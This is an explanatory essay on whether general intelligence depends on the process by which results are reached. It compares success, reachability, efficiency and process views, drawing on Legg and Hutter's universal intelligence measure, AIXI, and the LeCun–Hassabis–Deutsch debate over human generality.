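# Does general intelligence depend on how a result is reached, or only on whether it can be reached?

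## What the question asks

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and do well at a very wide range of things, including many that neither evolution nor a designer prepared the learner for. The usual starting point is a comparison between species. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. Humans have neither instinct, but they can study both structures and combine the designs, and they have also developed calculus and spaceflight. Chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA with humans and have brains about a third as large, but they learn far fewer kinds of things. Some factor or set of factors in the human brain must account for the gap, and "general intelligence" is a name for whatever that turns out to be.

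The term "general intelligence" deliberately leaves the mechanism open. A definition such as "reasoning with logical rules" would build in a hypothesis about the internal process, and anyone who doubted that hypothesis could no longer use the term for what everyone can observe, the breadth of human achievement. This is a good reason to leave mechanism out of the definition at first, but a weaker reason to leave it out permanently. Physicians once identified diseases by their symptoms and later regrouped many of them by cause, and the definition of general intelligence could change in a similar way.

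Generality is the breadth of tasks an agent can handle, which is separate from how well it does any one of them. A machine could in principle handle a broad range of tasks and still do all of them worse than people, so "generally intelligent" does not mean "at human level". Nor does it mean "able to do anything". Humans learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, and probably no mind that fits inside the universe could reverse a secure cryptographic hash, a scrambling function that is easy to compute but hard to undo.

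In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, psychologist Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, says there is no general intelligence, natural or artificial, because different problems call for different abilities and some abilities work against each other. For example, young children learn fast but plan badly because their minds change fast. The article also describes how Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded AI systems in 2023 by what the systems can do rather than how they do it. Morris gave a practical reason for this but acknowledged that how they do it raises important scientific questions. The conceptual question is whether one of two systems that would get the same results on every task could still be more generally intelligent because of how it gets them.

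Experiments alone cannot answer this question, because it is partly about which concept to adopt. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions using a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that an exact replacement for a vague everyday concept can be more or less satisfactory, but not simply right or wrong. He judged a replacement by its similarity to the everyday concept, its exactness, its usefulness for stating general laws, and its simplicity. He found that people who disagreed about probability had been talking about two different things, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no wider concept covered both. "General intelligence" may also refer to different things that no single concept covers.

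### Agents, policies and goals

Precise discussion of the subject mostly borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set it out as follows. An agent acts on an environment, and the environment returns an observation together with a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The two take turns, which produces a history of observations (o), rewards (r) and actions (a):

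o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or more generally a probability for each action, for every possible history. For example, π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that the agent takes action a₂ after the history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂. The environment μ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The agent's goal is to collect reward. Because the environment determines what earns reward, changing the environment can change the goal in the ordinary sense, for example from winning a game to solving a puzzle.

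In one example, a player guesses how many of two 50-cent coins will land heads and keeps both coins after a correct guess. One player guesses "one" every time, which is the best policy with fair coins and wins half the rounds. A second player counts the heads and changes the guess if the coins look biased. Both players make the same guesses while the counts look fair. If the coins nearly always land heads, the first player still guesses "one" and keeps losing.

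Legg and Hutter call π itself the agent. This report uses "agent" for the system and "policy" for its rule of action, so that two agents with different internal workings can share a policy. Legg and Hutter note that their framework does not specify "how the agent or the environment actually work", so π could describe a computer program or a person pushing buttons. They used this framework to build a measure that adds up an agent's success over all computable environments.

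### Functions and algorithms

A policy is a function from histories to actions, but "function" has two meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) distinguishes. In set theory, a function is a set of pairs, each input with its output, so two functions with the same pairs are the same function. In the lambda calculus, a notation for computation, a function is a rule for getting from the input to the output. "Add 1" and "add 2, then subtract 1" give the same pairs for every number, but they still seem to be different rules. It is less confusing to call the pairs a "function" and the step-by-step rule an "algorithm". Programmers need both words because, as lecture notes from the Chennai Mathematical Institute point out, all sorting algorithms define functions with the same pairs, but some sort far more efficiently than others.

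In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr used a supermarket cash register to distinguish three levels at which a machine can be described. The top level is what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because the rules shoppers expect a bill to follow (the order of the goods makes no difference, a refund cancels a purchase) define addition. The middle level is how the machine represents numbers and the algorithm it applies to them, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A child and a cash register may follow the same algorithm with quite different materials, since the child uses a pencil.

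Marr also observed that different algorithms for the same job tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio used this observation to compare their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes with human perception. Experiments persuaded them that the brain uses a different algorithm, but they kept their account of what it computes.

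### Four ways to multiply

Suppose that four systems can each multiply any two whole numbers from 0 to 999.

The first system is a stored table of all one million products. The German mathematician August Leopold Crelle published such a table on paper in 1820, and The Online Books Page lists an edition as late as 1906. The second is a long multiplication program. To multiply two three-digit numbers, it forms nine products of single digits, shifts them into place and adds them. The third is a neural network that was trained on many worked examples and learned a rule that also covers the rest. The fourth sends the two numbers to a calculator and copies the answer.

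Within this range nobody could tell the four apart by their answers. The problem 1,234 × 5,678 separates them.

The table has no entry for 1,234 × 5,678, and adding one more digit to each number would make the table a hundred times as large. Crelle's tables can be used to multiply numbers above one thousand, as their title promised, but the user has to apply a method: split each number into thousands and a remainder (1 and 234, 5 and 678), look up the four products 1 × 5, 1 × 678, 234 × 5 and 234 × 678, and add them with the correct place values to get 7,006,652. That method is an algorithm, and it isn't in the table. The program for long multiplication needs sixteen products of single digits instead of nine and otherwise runs as before, unless its programmer limited it to three-digit numbers.

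How well the learner multiplies depends on which rule it found. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, reported that language models still failed at multi-digit multiplication, and they analysed one model that had learned it. The network formed products of pairs of digits, stored them and retrieved them later, a method similar to the one taught in school. According to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), many earlier networks that trained only on questions and answers did poorly on numbers longer than those in training. Special formatting of the data extended their range to two or three times the training length, with high but imperfect accuracy. The paper's own learners, which in one set-up trained on multiplications with numbers of at most five digits, made no errors on long, highly symmetric problems as far as the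 experimenters could test. Some systems that are said to have learned the rule from examples therefore break down at four digits, while others do not.

The fourth system multiplies as well as its calculator does. An eight-digit display can show every product of two four-digit numbers, the largest being 99,980,001, but not every product of two five-digit numbers. Without the calculator, the system cannot multiply 2 by 3. Outside help can also let a learner solve larger problems than it was trained on. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a network was trained to write out its steps and use a tool, on multiplication problems whose first number had at most 20 digits. It then multiplied numbers of up to 1,000 digits, the longest in the test.

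### Five meanings of "how"

The four multipliers differ in several ways at once, so an argument about "how" a system gets its results can shift from one difference to another without anyone noticing.

| Meaning of "how" | Stored table | Long multiplication | Learner | Calculator user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing spent | One look-up per answer, much memory | Nine digit products and some additions | One run of the network per answer, far more in training | Very little of its own |
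| Prior knowledge and experience | All one million answers | The method and the products of single digits | Worked examples | How to operate a calculator |
| Inner mechanism | Retrieval | Digit-by-digit calculation | Whatever rule training produced | Sending and copying |
| Whether people can follow it | Yes | Yes | Often only after long study | Yes, up to the calculator's casing |
| Outside means | None | None | None | The calculator |

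These can vary independently. The table is the fastest of the four at answering, but somebody had to work out a million products to fill it, so its rank on computing depends on whether that work counts. Experience can also differ when the mechanism is the same. Two learners might end up with the same rule, one after a thousand examples and the other after nine hundred thousand. From then on, they would give the same answers through the same internal steps.

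Whether people can follow the route to a result depends on the people. Long multiplication is opaque to a four-year-old. When Bai and colleagues worked out what their network was doing, its route became less opaque to them, but the network had not changed. Opacity is therefore different from mechanism, although the two often come up together.

The last row depends on what counts as part of the agent. If the calculator is part of the fourth system, that system multiplies with its own parts. Crelle's readers raise the same question, but in their case the person adds to what the tool can do, since a reader who knows the splitting method can use the book to multiply numbers it doesn't cover.

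### Four views of generality

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought "Can machines think?" too unclear to answer and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing wanted to admit machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. He also considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called the objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. By that reply, success in the game is enough, though a machine that fails might still be thinking in some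 other way.

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) sorts the current debate over artificial general intelligence into two visions, one centred on external performance and the other on internal process. Two categories are not enough, because some positions fit neither. Someone who asks how many examples a learner needed is asking how it reached a result, but need not care what is inside the learner. It is also possible to care about the results a system could achieve in unlimited time and have no interest in its score today. Legg and Hutter encountered this difficulty when considering whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can do more now, but the child adapts quickly. They traced the disagreement to time scale, that is, whether an agent must manage a task at once, after a short period of learning, or only eventually.

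Four views cover the main positions.

- On the success view, an agent is general to the extent that it achieves goals across many environments, whatever happens inside it.
- On the reachability view, an agent is general if, given enough time and memory, no attainable result is closed to it in principle, an attainable result being one that some possible agent could bring about from the same starting point.
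- On the efficiency view, generality lies in how little experience, prior knowledge or computing an agent needs to master something new.
- On the process view, whether an agent is intelligent depends partly on its inner workings even when its behaviour is fixed, as the philosopher Ned Block argued with an imagined machine that looks up every reply in a table.

Writers often combine these views. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain of tasks, "given sufficient time and information", and presents this as Legg and Hutter's idea refined by the AI researcher François Chollet's emphasis on acquiring skills efficiently. This definition is close to the reachability view, since it allows for slow learning, which the efficiency view treats as a serious shortcoming. The paper does not specify a mechanism,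 and it acknowledges that humans, individually and as a civilisation, are the only example of general intelligence anyone has been able to study. Humans combine breadth, fast learning and particular inner workings, so observing them does not by itself show which of these should define general intelligence in a system that has only some of them.

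## Generality as success across many goals

Psychologists mostly define intelligence in terms of some kind of success. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, looked at six of these definitions and found that they all state or imply the same elements: an individual with an objective, surroundings that may hold surprises, and an ability to do well there by learning. They summarized these elements by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent can fit this definition without being the best at anything. A newcomer to a game usually loses to a specialist at first, but it still qualifies if it learns to do well at that game and many others.

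Like the term "general intelligence" itself, the definition does not specify a mechanism, so it can be applied equally to a dog, a person or a program. It also excludes a pocket calculator, which is better at arithmetic than any human but can do nothing else.

### From a sentence to a number

In their 2007 paper, Legg and Hutter turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the policy π. The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) measures how well the policy does in that environment, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum.

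V(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π collects in environment μ, averaged over chance outcomes. This total depends on how early reward is weighted against later reward. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36. After 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. To avoid a setting that users of the measure could adjust to favour either agent, Legg and Hutter admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The weighting of early and late reward is therefore built into each environment, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

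An environment is computable if a program could work out the probability of each next observation and reward from the history so far. Coin tossing qualifies, since a program can calculate the odds even though it can't predict the tosses. Legg and Hutter chose the set of computable environments because it is very large and no known law of standard physics falls outside it.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random binary digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits can print them. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so the definition needs a fixed reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. Each additional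 bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally and still give a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. Intelligence tests treat 10 as the correct answer, and an agent that reasons this way will do better on average if simple environments count for more. A complex environment can still be easy, for example if it has a very intricate structure but gives full reward whatever the agent does.

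For example, suppose a chess program scores 1 in a single environment with a complexity of 10 bits and 0 everywhere else. Its universal intelligence is 2^(−10) × 1, or about 0.001. A simple learner scores 0.5 in two environments, one of 2 bits and one of 3 bits, and 0 elsewhere. Its total is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.1875. The chess program would need perfect scores in 192 different 10-bit environments to match the learner, and a real description of chess would take far more than 10 bits.

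Legg and Hutter made the same comparison between Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a very basic learner. The learner keeps a table of what it observed, what it then did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. Deep Blue would miss even trivial regularities outside chess, so they ranked the basic learner higher. They also noted that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

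They also showed how the score rises as a learner improves. In one environment, the agent earns reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The basic learner cannot discover this because it keeps no record of its previous action, but a learner whose table goes back two steps can. In another, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two rounds, climbing yields more than five times as much reward as resting. An agent that considers only the next reward will mostly stay at the bottom, while one that adds up the next two rewards will climb. The resulting ranking is the one most people would give.

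No program can compute K for every environment, so Υ defines intelligence but can't be used directly as a test. Legg and Hutter suggested that a practical test could approximate Υ by running an agent in a large sample of environments and using a computable substitute for K.

### The best possible agent

The formula also sets an upper limit on Υ, which is reached by an agent that Hutter had already described and named AIXI. At each step AIXI considers every computable environment that fits the history so far, giving more weight to those that are simple and that made the history likely. It calculates the average reward that each possible course of action would bring across this weighted mixture, then takes the first action of the best course. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) equates having the highest possible Υ with being optimal for such a mixture. The two are equivalent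 because Υ is the reward that a policy can expect from the mixture. No computer can run AIXI, for the same reason that no computer can calculate Υ.

Legg and Hutter cited a proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. This condition excludes many environments. For example, two worlds might look the same at the start, but in one the left door leads to full reward forever and the right door to none, while in the other the doors are reversed. Someone who knew which world this was would choose correctly, but no single policy can be sure of doing well in both, because the doors open only once. The proof applies to environments where mistakes do no permanent damage, such as prediction and classification tasks, worlds in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, and repeated choices among slot machines with unknown payouts.

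Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, pointed out that this theorem does not cover the set of all computable environments, because no policy becomes optimal in every one of them. AIXI also fails a weaker standard, which requires performance to approach the optimum only on average over time. An agent called BayesExp meets that standard, but it has to explore so much that it takes actions it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by walking into an inescapable trap, where hardly any reward is left, and collecting what little there is.

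A high score over all environments doesn't guarantee good performance in a particular one either. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI starts with no knowledge of Earth. Google's driving system has that knowledge, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

### Why inner workings drop out

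AIXI has a systematic way of choosing, but it is scored only on its results. Legg and Hutter describe their attitude as "to not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside". If an agent does well, they don't mark it down for using a lot of computation or relying on a gigantic table of stored answers.

They argue that an inner quality such as understanding either improves an agent's performance in some well-defined situation or does not. If it does, Υ already includes the effect, because the sum covers all such situations. If it doesn't, it makes no practical difference, and it is hard to say what "understanding" would mean. They apply the same reasoning to consciousness, creativity and emotion. The argument is powerful because it lets people who define intelligence by success accept that inner workings matter and still leave them out of the definition.

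But the argument depends on the sum covering every environment, and no real test does. Two agents with equal scores on a sample can differ widely elsewhere, as the stored multiplication table and the long multiplication program do beyond 999. Legg and Hutter made a similar point about IQ tests, which are based on the assumption that the person taking them is not a collection of special-purpose algorithms. A computer may be such a collection, and it can get a respectable score while being next to useless at anything else. Someone who holds the success view therefore still has a reason to look inside an agent, because how it works is evidence of how it will do in environments that nobody has tried.

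Luck can let a less intelligent agent do better than a more intelligent one, which might seem to be another reason to consider how a result is reached. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note, and if the player says no, the questioner keeps it. After trying both answers a few times, a sensible player will say yes every time. But in the thirteenth round, the questioner will shoot a player who says yes. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

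Saying yes was still the more intelligent choice, and averaging over environments shows this without inspecting the players' reasoning. The deadly game is only one of many environments. The same game without the shooting is simpler, because describing the deadly version requires the extra rule and the number of the round. If these take ten more bits, the deadly version has about a thousandth of the weight of the harmless one. In another version, about equally complex, the thirteenth "no" is fatal. The two dangers roughly cancel out, which leaves the ten dollars for saying yes. Intelligence therefore depends on expected success, and the dim player's habits do badly by that standard.

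A programmer typing at random could still, by an extraordinary accident, produce a policy that does well nearly everywhere, and its Υ score would be as high as if it had been designed to do so. This is easier to accept than giving credit for a lucky answer in one game, because the agent would keep succeeding almost anywhere it was placed.

Leike and Hutter note that if every reward r becomes 1 − r, AIXI turns into an agent that seeks the worst results. It predicts and plans as well as AIXI does but gets the lowest possible score. With a suitably symmetrical reference machine, a random agent scores 1/2, and scoring far below that takes as much skill as scoring far above it. Υ measures success at the goal that each environment sets, so an agent that is equally good at pursuing the opposite goal appears to have no intelligence.

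### Which goals count, and for how much

Defining general intelligence as success across many goals need not make wealth or high office a form of it, even though an heir to a fortune or a head of state can achieve many goals that a poor genius cannot. The formula compares policies within the same environment, which includes money in the bank and a staff that obeys orders. A fair comparison therefore gives the fortune to both the heir and the genius, or to neither. Looser versions of the success view, which judge an agent by what it has achieved in the world or by how much it earns, have to correct for the starting point in some other way. What an agent knows at the start, unlike its wealth, is part of its policy and counts fully toward Υ.

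A mathematical objection is that no agent can be better than another over all problems. It comes from the "no free lunch" theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. For example, suppose an agent has seen the binary digits 0, 1, 0 and has to predict the fourth. Of the sixteen possible four-digit sequences, one continues this beginning with 0 and one continues it with 1, and every other three-digit beginning has the same even split. If all sixteen sequences count equally, every method of prediction is right half the time, including always betting against the pattern.

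Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, whereas Υ gives long regular sequences more weight than irregular ones. An agent that spots regularities therefore gains more than it loses. The reply is correct, but it makes an agent's score depend on the choice of weights.

The weights in turn depend on the reference machine. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. That hardly matters when K is millions of bits and only its approximate size is of interest, but a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. In the toy case, suppose a different reference machine has the rules of chess built in, so the chess environment takes 1 bit and the learner's two environments take 9 and 10 bits. The chess program now scores 0.5 and the learner about 0.0015.

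Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of machine can change the order of agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter later proved how large it can be:

- For any agent that a computer can run, some reference machine puts its score as close as one likes to the maximum. This includes an agent that does nothing.
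- For any version of AIXI, some reference machine gives it a score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1.
- If AIXI itself uses a badly chosen machine to weigh its hypotheses, its score on the original scale can be as close as one likes to the minimum.

The proof of AIXI's low score uses an environment in which the first action AIXI would choose leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. The score is then calculated with a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight.

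Leike and Hutter gave the badly built AIXI what they called a dogmatic prior, which makes the agent almost certain from the start that any departure from a particular routine will be followed by zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields even a little reward, the agent sticks to it and so never learns that this belief is false.

Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective". Their results show what some reference machine can do, and they said that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural. Measures based on the ordinary machines that a computer scientist would choose might still broadly agree. But "natural" is hard to define. One could require that two machines need only short programs to imitate each other, but then one of them has to serve as the standard. Markus Müller tried to weight the machines by how easily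 they simulate one another, and found that no stable set of weights exists.

Comparing agents without weighting the environments does not work either. One might call an agent more general than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Earlier work had shown that no agent beats AIXI in this sense, and Leike and Hutter showed that the same is true of every agent. If two policies ever act differently after the same history, there is a computable environment that produces this history and then gives full reward forever after one action and none after the other. Any ranking over all computable environments therefore needs a judgement about which environments matter more.

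The philosopher Kenny Easwaran reached a similar conclusion in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He finds it implausible that anything could be a universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense unless one probability distribution over problems is objectively correct. This is a serious problem for a single scale meant to be independent of anyone's interests. It is less of a problem for the success view in general, because people can choose and state a range of goals, then compare agents over it.

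### Breadth and level

Υ is also a single total, so agents that differ in breadth can get the same value. The learner in the toy case got 0.1875 by scoring 0.5 in each of two environments. An agent that scores 0.75 in the 2-bit environment and 0 everywhere else also gets 0.1875.

Two numbers can keep breadth apart from level. Sort the tasks by difficulty, and let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. Generality depends on how closely the curve resembles a step, with everything solved up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. The calculation needs one more quantity, M, which is the area under h · ψ(h). The agent's spread is then

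S = √(2M − Ψ²)

and its generality is 1/S. A perfect step has a spread of 0 and therefore infinite generality.

Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and that half of the tasks at every level are chess problems.

| Agent | What it solves | Capability Ψ | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | Every task up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Chess specialist | Every chess problem, nothing else | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
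| Simple assistant | Every task up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 | Infinite |

The all-rounder and the chess specialist are equally capable, but only the all-rounder is general. The simple assistant is just as general as the all-rounder but much less capable. Measuring generality this way also removes a difficulty for the success view. No agent with limited resources can solve everything, but "general" can mean solving all kinds of tasks up to some level.

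Comparing an agent's scores across subjects would be a simpler way to measure generality, but the result would depend on how the tester divided the subjects. Sorting tasks by difficulty avoids this problem but requires a scale of difficulty. A scale based on how many other agents fail a task changes with the group of agents. A scale based on the memory or number of steps a solution needs depends on how tasks can be solved, though not on how the tested agent solves them.

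### Human abilities as the standard

A common way to decide which goals count is to use the tasks people can do. In their 2023 scheme, Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind followed the principle "capabilities, not processes" and graded how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it handles.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that generally intelligent systems already exist. They informally defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Daily Nous reports that they accept no sharp threshold, since people can tell without one that humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly does not. People judge one another by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and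 Chen and colleagues want the same standard for machines. They also deny that an intelligent system needs goals of its own, and compare current language models to an oracle that gives accurate answers only when consulted.

People infer intelligence from behaviour, but this does not show that intelligence consists in behaviour, just as inferring an infection from a fever does not show that the infection consists in the fever. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a similar objection in the discussion on Daily Nous. He holds that people first understand intelligence from their own case, then attribute it to others when they have good reason to think those others are doing something similar. Part of the evidence is knowing that an answer came from an unaided human, and that part is missing with a machine. He argues that a quick look is enough to tell that the fruit in a grocery store was grown,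 but would not be enough for a shopper who knew that many people had been making imitation fruit.

Maudlin's objection has little force against Legg and Hutter, who define intelligence as success across environments rather than treating success as a sign of something else. It has more force against Chen and colleagues, who define intelligence in terms of tasks but also make an argument about how people recognise it in one another. Only the definition makes inner workings irrelevant, and Maudlin rejects it.

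A critic can also accept the success view but dispute the evidence. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that benchmarks evaluate specific capabilities under controlled conditions, so success on them does not entail general intelligence. This objection is about the range of tests, so wider testing could in principle answer it.

Using human tasks as the standard also causes problems in some cases. Another commenter on Daily Nous, Daniel Story, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do and then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans, although some human cognitive tasks involve moving around the physical world. The human standard can also give different results from Υ. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score especially high on their measure compared with some learning algorithms,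 because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses.

Easwaran is willing to call humans more general than thermostats, calculators and probably most bacteria, even though each does better than people at some kinds of problem. He thinks corporations, Wikipedia, some neural networks and a good number of animals differ too much from human intelligence for either side to count as "more general", and that each has its own range of generality.

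## Generality as what can be reached at all

A score for success across many environments depends on how much weight each environment gets, and nobody has found a neutral set of weights. The reachability view needs no weights because it defines generality only by whether the agent could, in principle, reach every attainable result. On this view, a student who would need ten thousand years to master every subject is as general as one who would need ten, and both are more general than a brilliant specialist who could never learn a second subject.

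This makes generality all-or-nothing. A score can always rise a little, but an agent either has a limit of this kind or it doesn't.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, is the best-known defender of this view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. According to a review on the website Fourmilab, people can in principle do this either by persisting with guesses and criticism or by building the instruments and computers they need.

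Deutsch argues from the universality of computation. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he says that some program on a general-purpose computer can imitate whatever the laws of physics require an object to do, as closely as anyone likes, given enough time and memory. A brain is a physical object, so some program could do what a brain does. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) also argues in the opposite direction. All thinking is computation, and any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other. Human brains can therefore think anything that an artificial mind can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and technology can make up for both. He rejects the worry that machines might one day be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond insects.

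Deutsch thinks that this ability arrived in a jump, as other systems have become universal through a small change. One of his examples is writing. A script made of pictures needs a new sign for every new word. Once it has signs for sounds, scribes can use it to write every word in the language, including words that nobody has coined yet, even if they only wanted to write a few more names. Deutsch allows that there could be intermediate levels of universality between a thinking machine and a universal explainer, but he knows of no plausible argument for them. He also argues that because humans have the ability and apes don't, the information for it must lie in the relatively few genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees. This is compatible with a jump but doesn't establish one, since a few genes could also strengthen an existing ability gradually.

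A universal explainer may achieve very little. Deutsch holds that prehistoric people had brains capable of science, yet their way of life barely changed for hundreds of thousands of years. He blames cultures that trained children to fear anything new. On the success view, those people would do badly in any environment that rewards invention, even though Deutsch thinks they had the same potential as later physicists.

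The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Deutsch whether all people can explain what the smartest people can. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24% of Americans fell into the lowest level of literacy, where people cannot total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether people at that level could create the theory of quantum computing. If they couldn't, he suggested, Deutsch's theory that people are universal explainers would fail. One possible reply, based on Deutsch's account of prehistory, is that failing to do something, even for a very long time, doesn't show that the brain was incapable of it. But if that reply is right, no observed failure could ever count against the theory.

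### Running any program and thinking any thought

The universality that Deutsch takes from physics is close to Turing completeness. A system is Turing-complete if it can run any program, given unlimited memory. Nearly every programming language has this property, and so does something as simple as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few fixed rules. A new laptop with nothing installed also has it, apart from its finite memory, but it cannot explain anything.

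"Closed to it in principle" can therefore mean two things. It might mean that nobody could ever supply a program that would get the agent to the result, in which case almost nothing is closed to the laptop. Or it might mean that the agent would never get there by itself, starting from what it has and what it can find out. Only the second reading is relevant to intelligence, and Deutsch needs it. In *Creative blocks*, the full version of his 2012 essay, he says that what sets human brains apart is "qualitatively different from all other functionalities" and that nobody can specify it the way they specify a program's other attributes.

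Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and then criticising the guesses. He contrasts this with chess programs, which have far too many possible continuations to search them all. Every improvement since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from confining the search more tightly to branches likely to lead to checkmate. A person can also decide in the middle of a game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or invent a new game. Deutsch says that understanding is also a search, but one without a preset objective, because people make up and revise their objectives along the way. No one could prove from the starting state of such a mind that a given idea will never occur to it.

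There is a gap between Deutsch's physics and this conclusion. If a person with a pencil and unlimited paper carried out by hand a program that imitates a far more capable mind, the work would take billions of years, but time doesn't matter on the reachability view. At the end, the person would have the other mind's answer on paper and might not understand a word of it. The universality of computation shows that a brain with enough paper can produce any answer a computer can. Deutsch reserves "thinking" for processes that create understanding, so he needs the stronger claim that a brain can understand anything. He could reply that nothing prevents the person from working out what all the steps meant, but that assumes the claim he set out to prove.

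### The dispute over whether humans are general

Deutsch's opponents deny that humans have the universality he describes. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported the most public dispute, in December 2025. LeCun, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks the term really means human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." His example was chess, which humans play badly compared with machines because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of moves.

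Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he said that a system that is general in the sense that a Turing machine is could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models are "approximate Turing Machines". He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

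LeCun and his co-authors replied at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing the two terms and say that humans have neither universal intelligence nor general intelligence in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, and argue that it would hardly matter if they were, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They think humans feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots, and that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history, seems good at chess only because people compare him with other people.

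Humans can learn only a tiny fraction of the possible ways to sort things into classes. Consider pictures made of 60 squares, each black or white. There are about 10¹⁸ such pictures, and for nearly every way of sorting them into two classes, no rule is much shorter than a full list of the pictures and their classes. An agent with far less than 10¹⁸ bits of memory cannot learn such a sorting. Every finite agent has a limit of this kind, including any machine that anyone could build, so the limit is a poor reason to call humans in particular specialised.

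Some machines do play chess better than humans. But LeCun attributes this to humans' lack of speed and memory, which are the limits that Hassabis and Deutsch set aside. Carlsen could in principle work through a chess program's calculations on paper.

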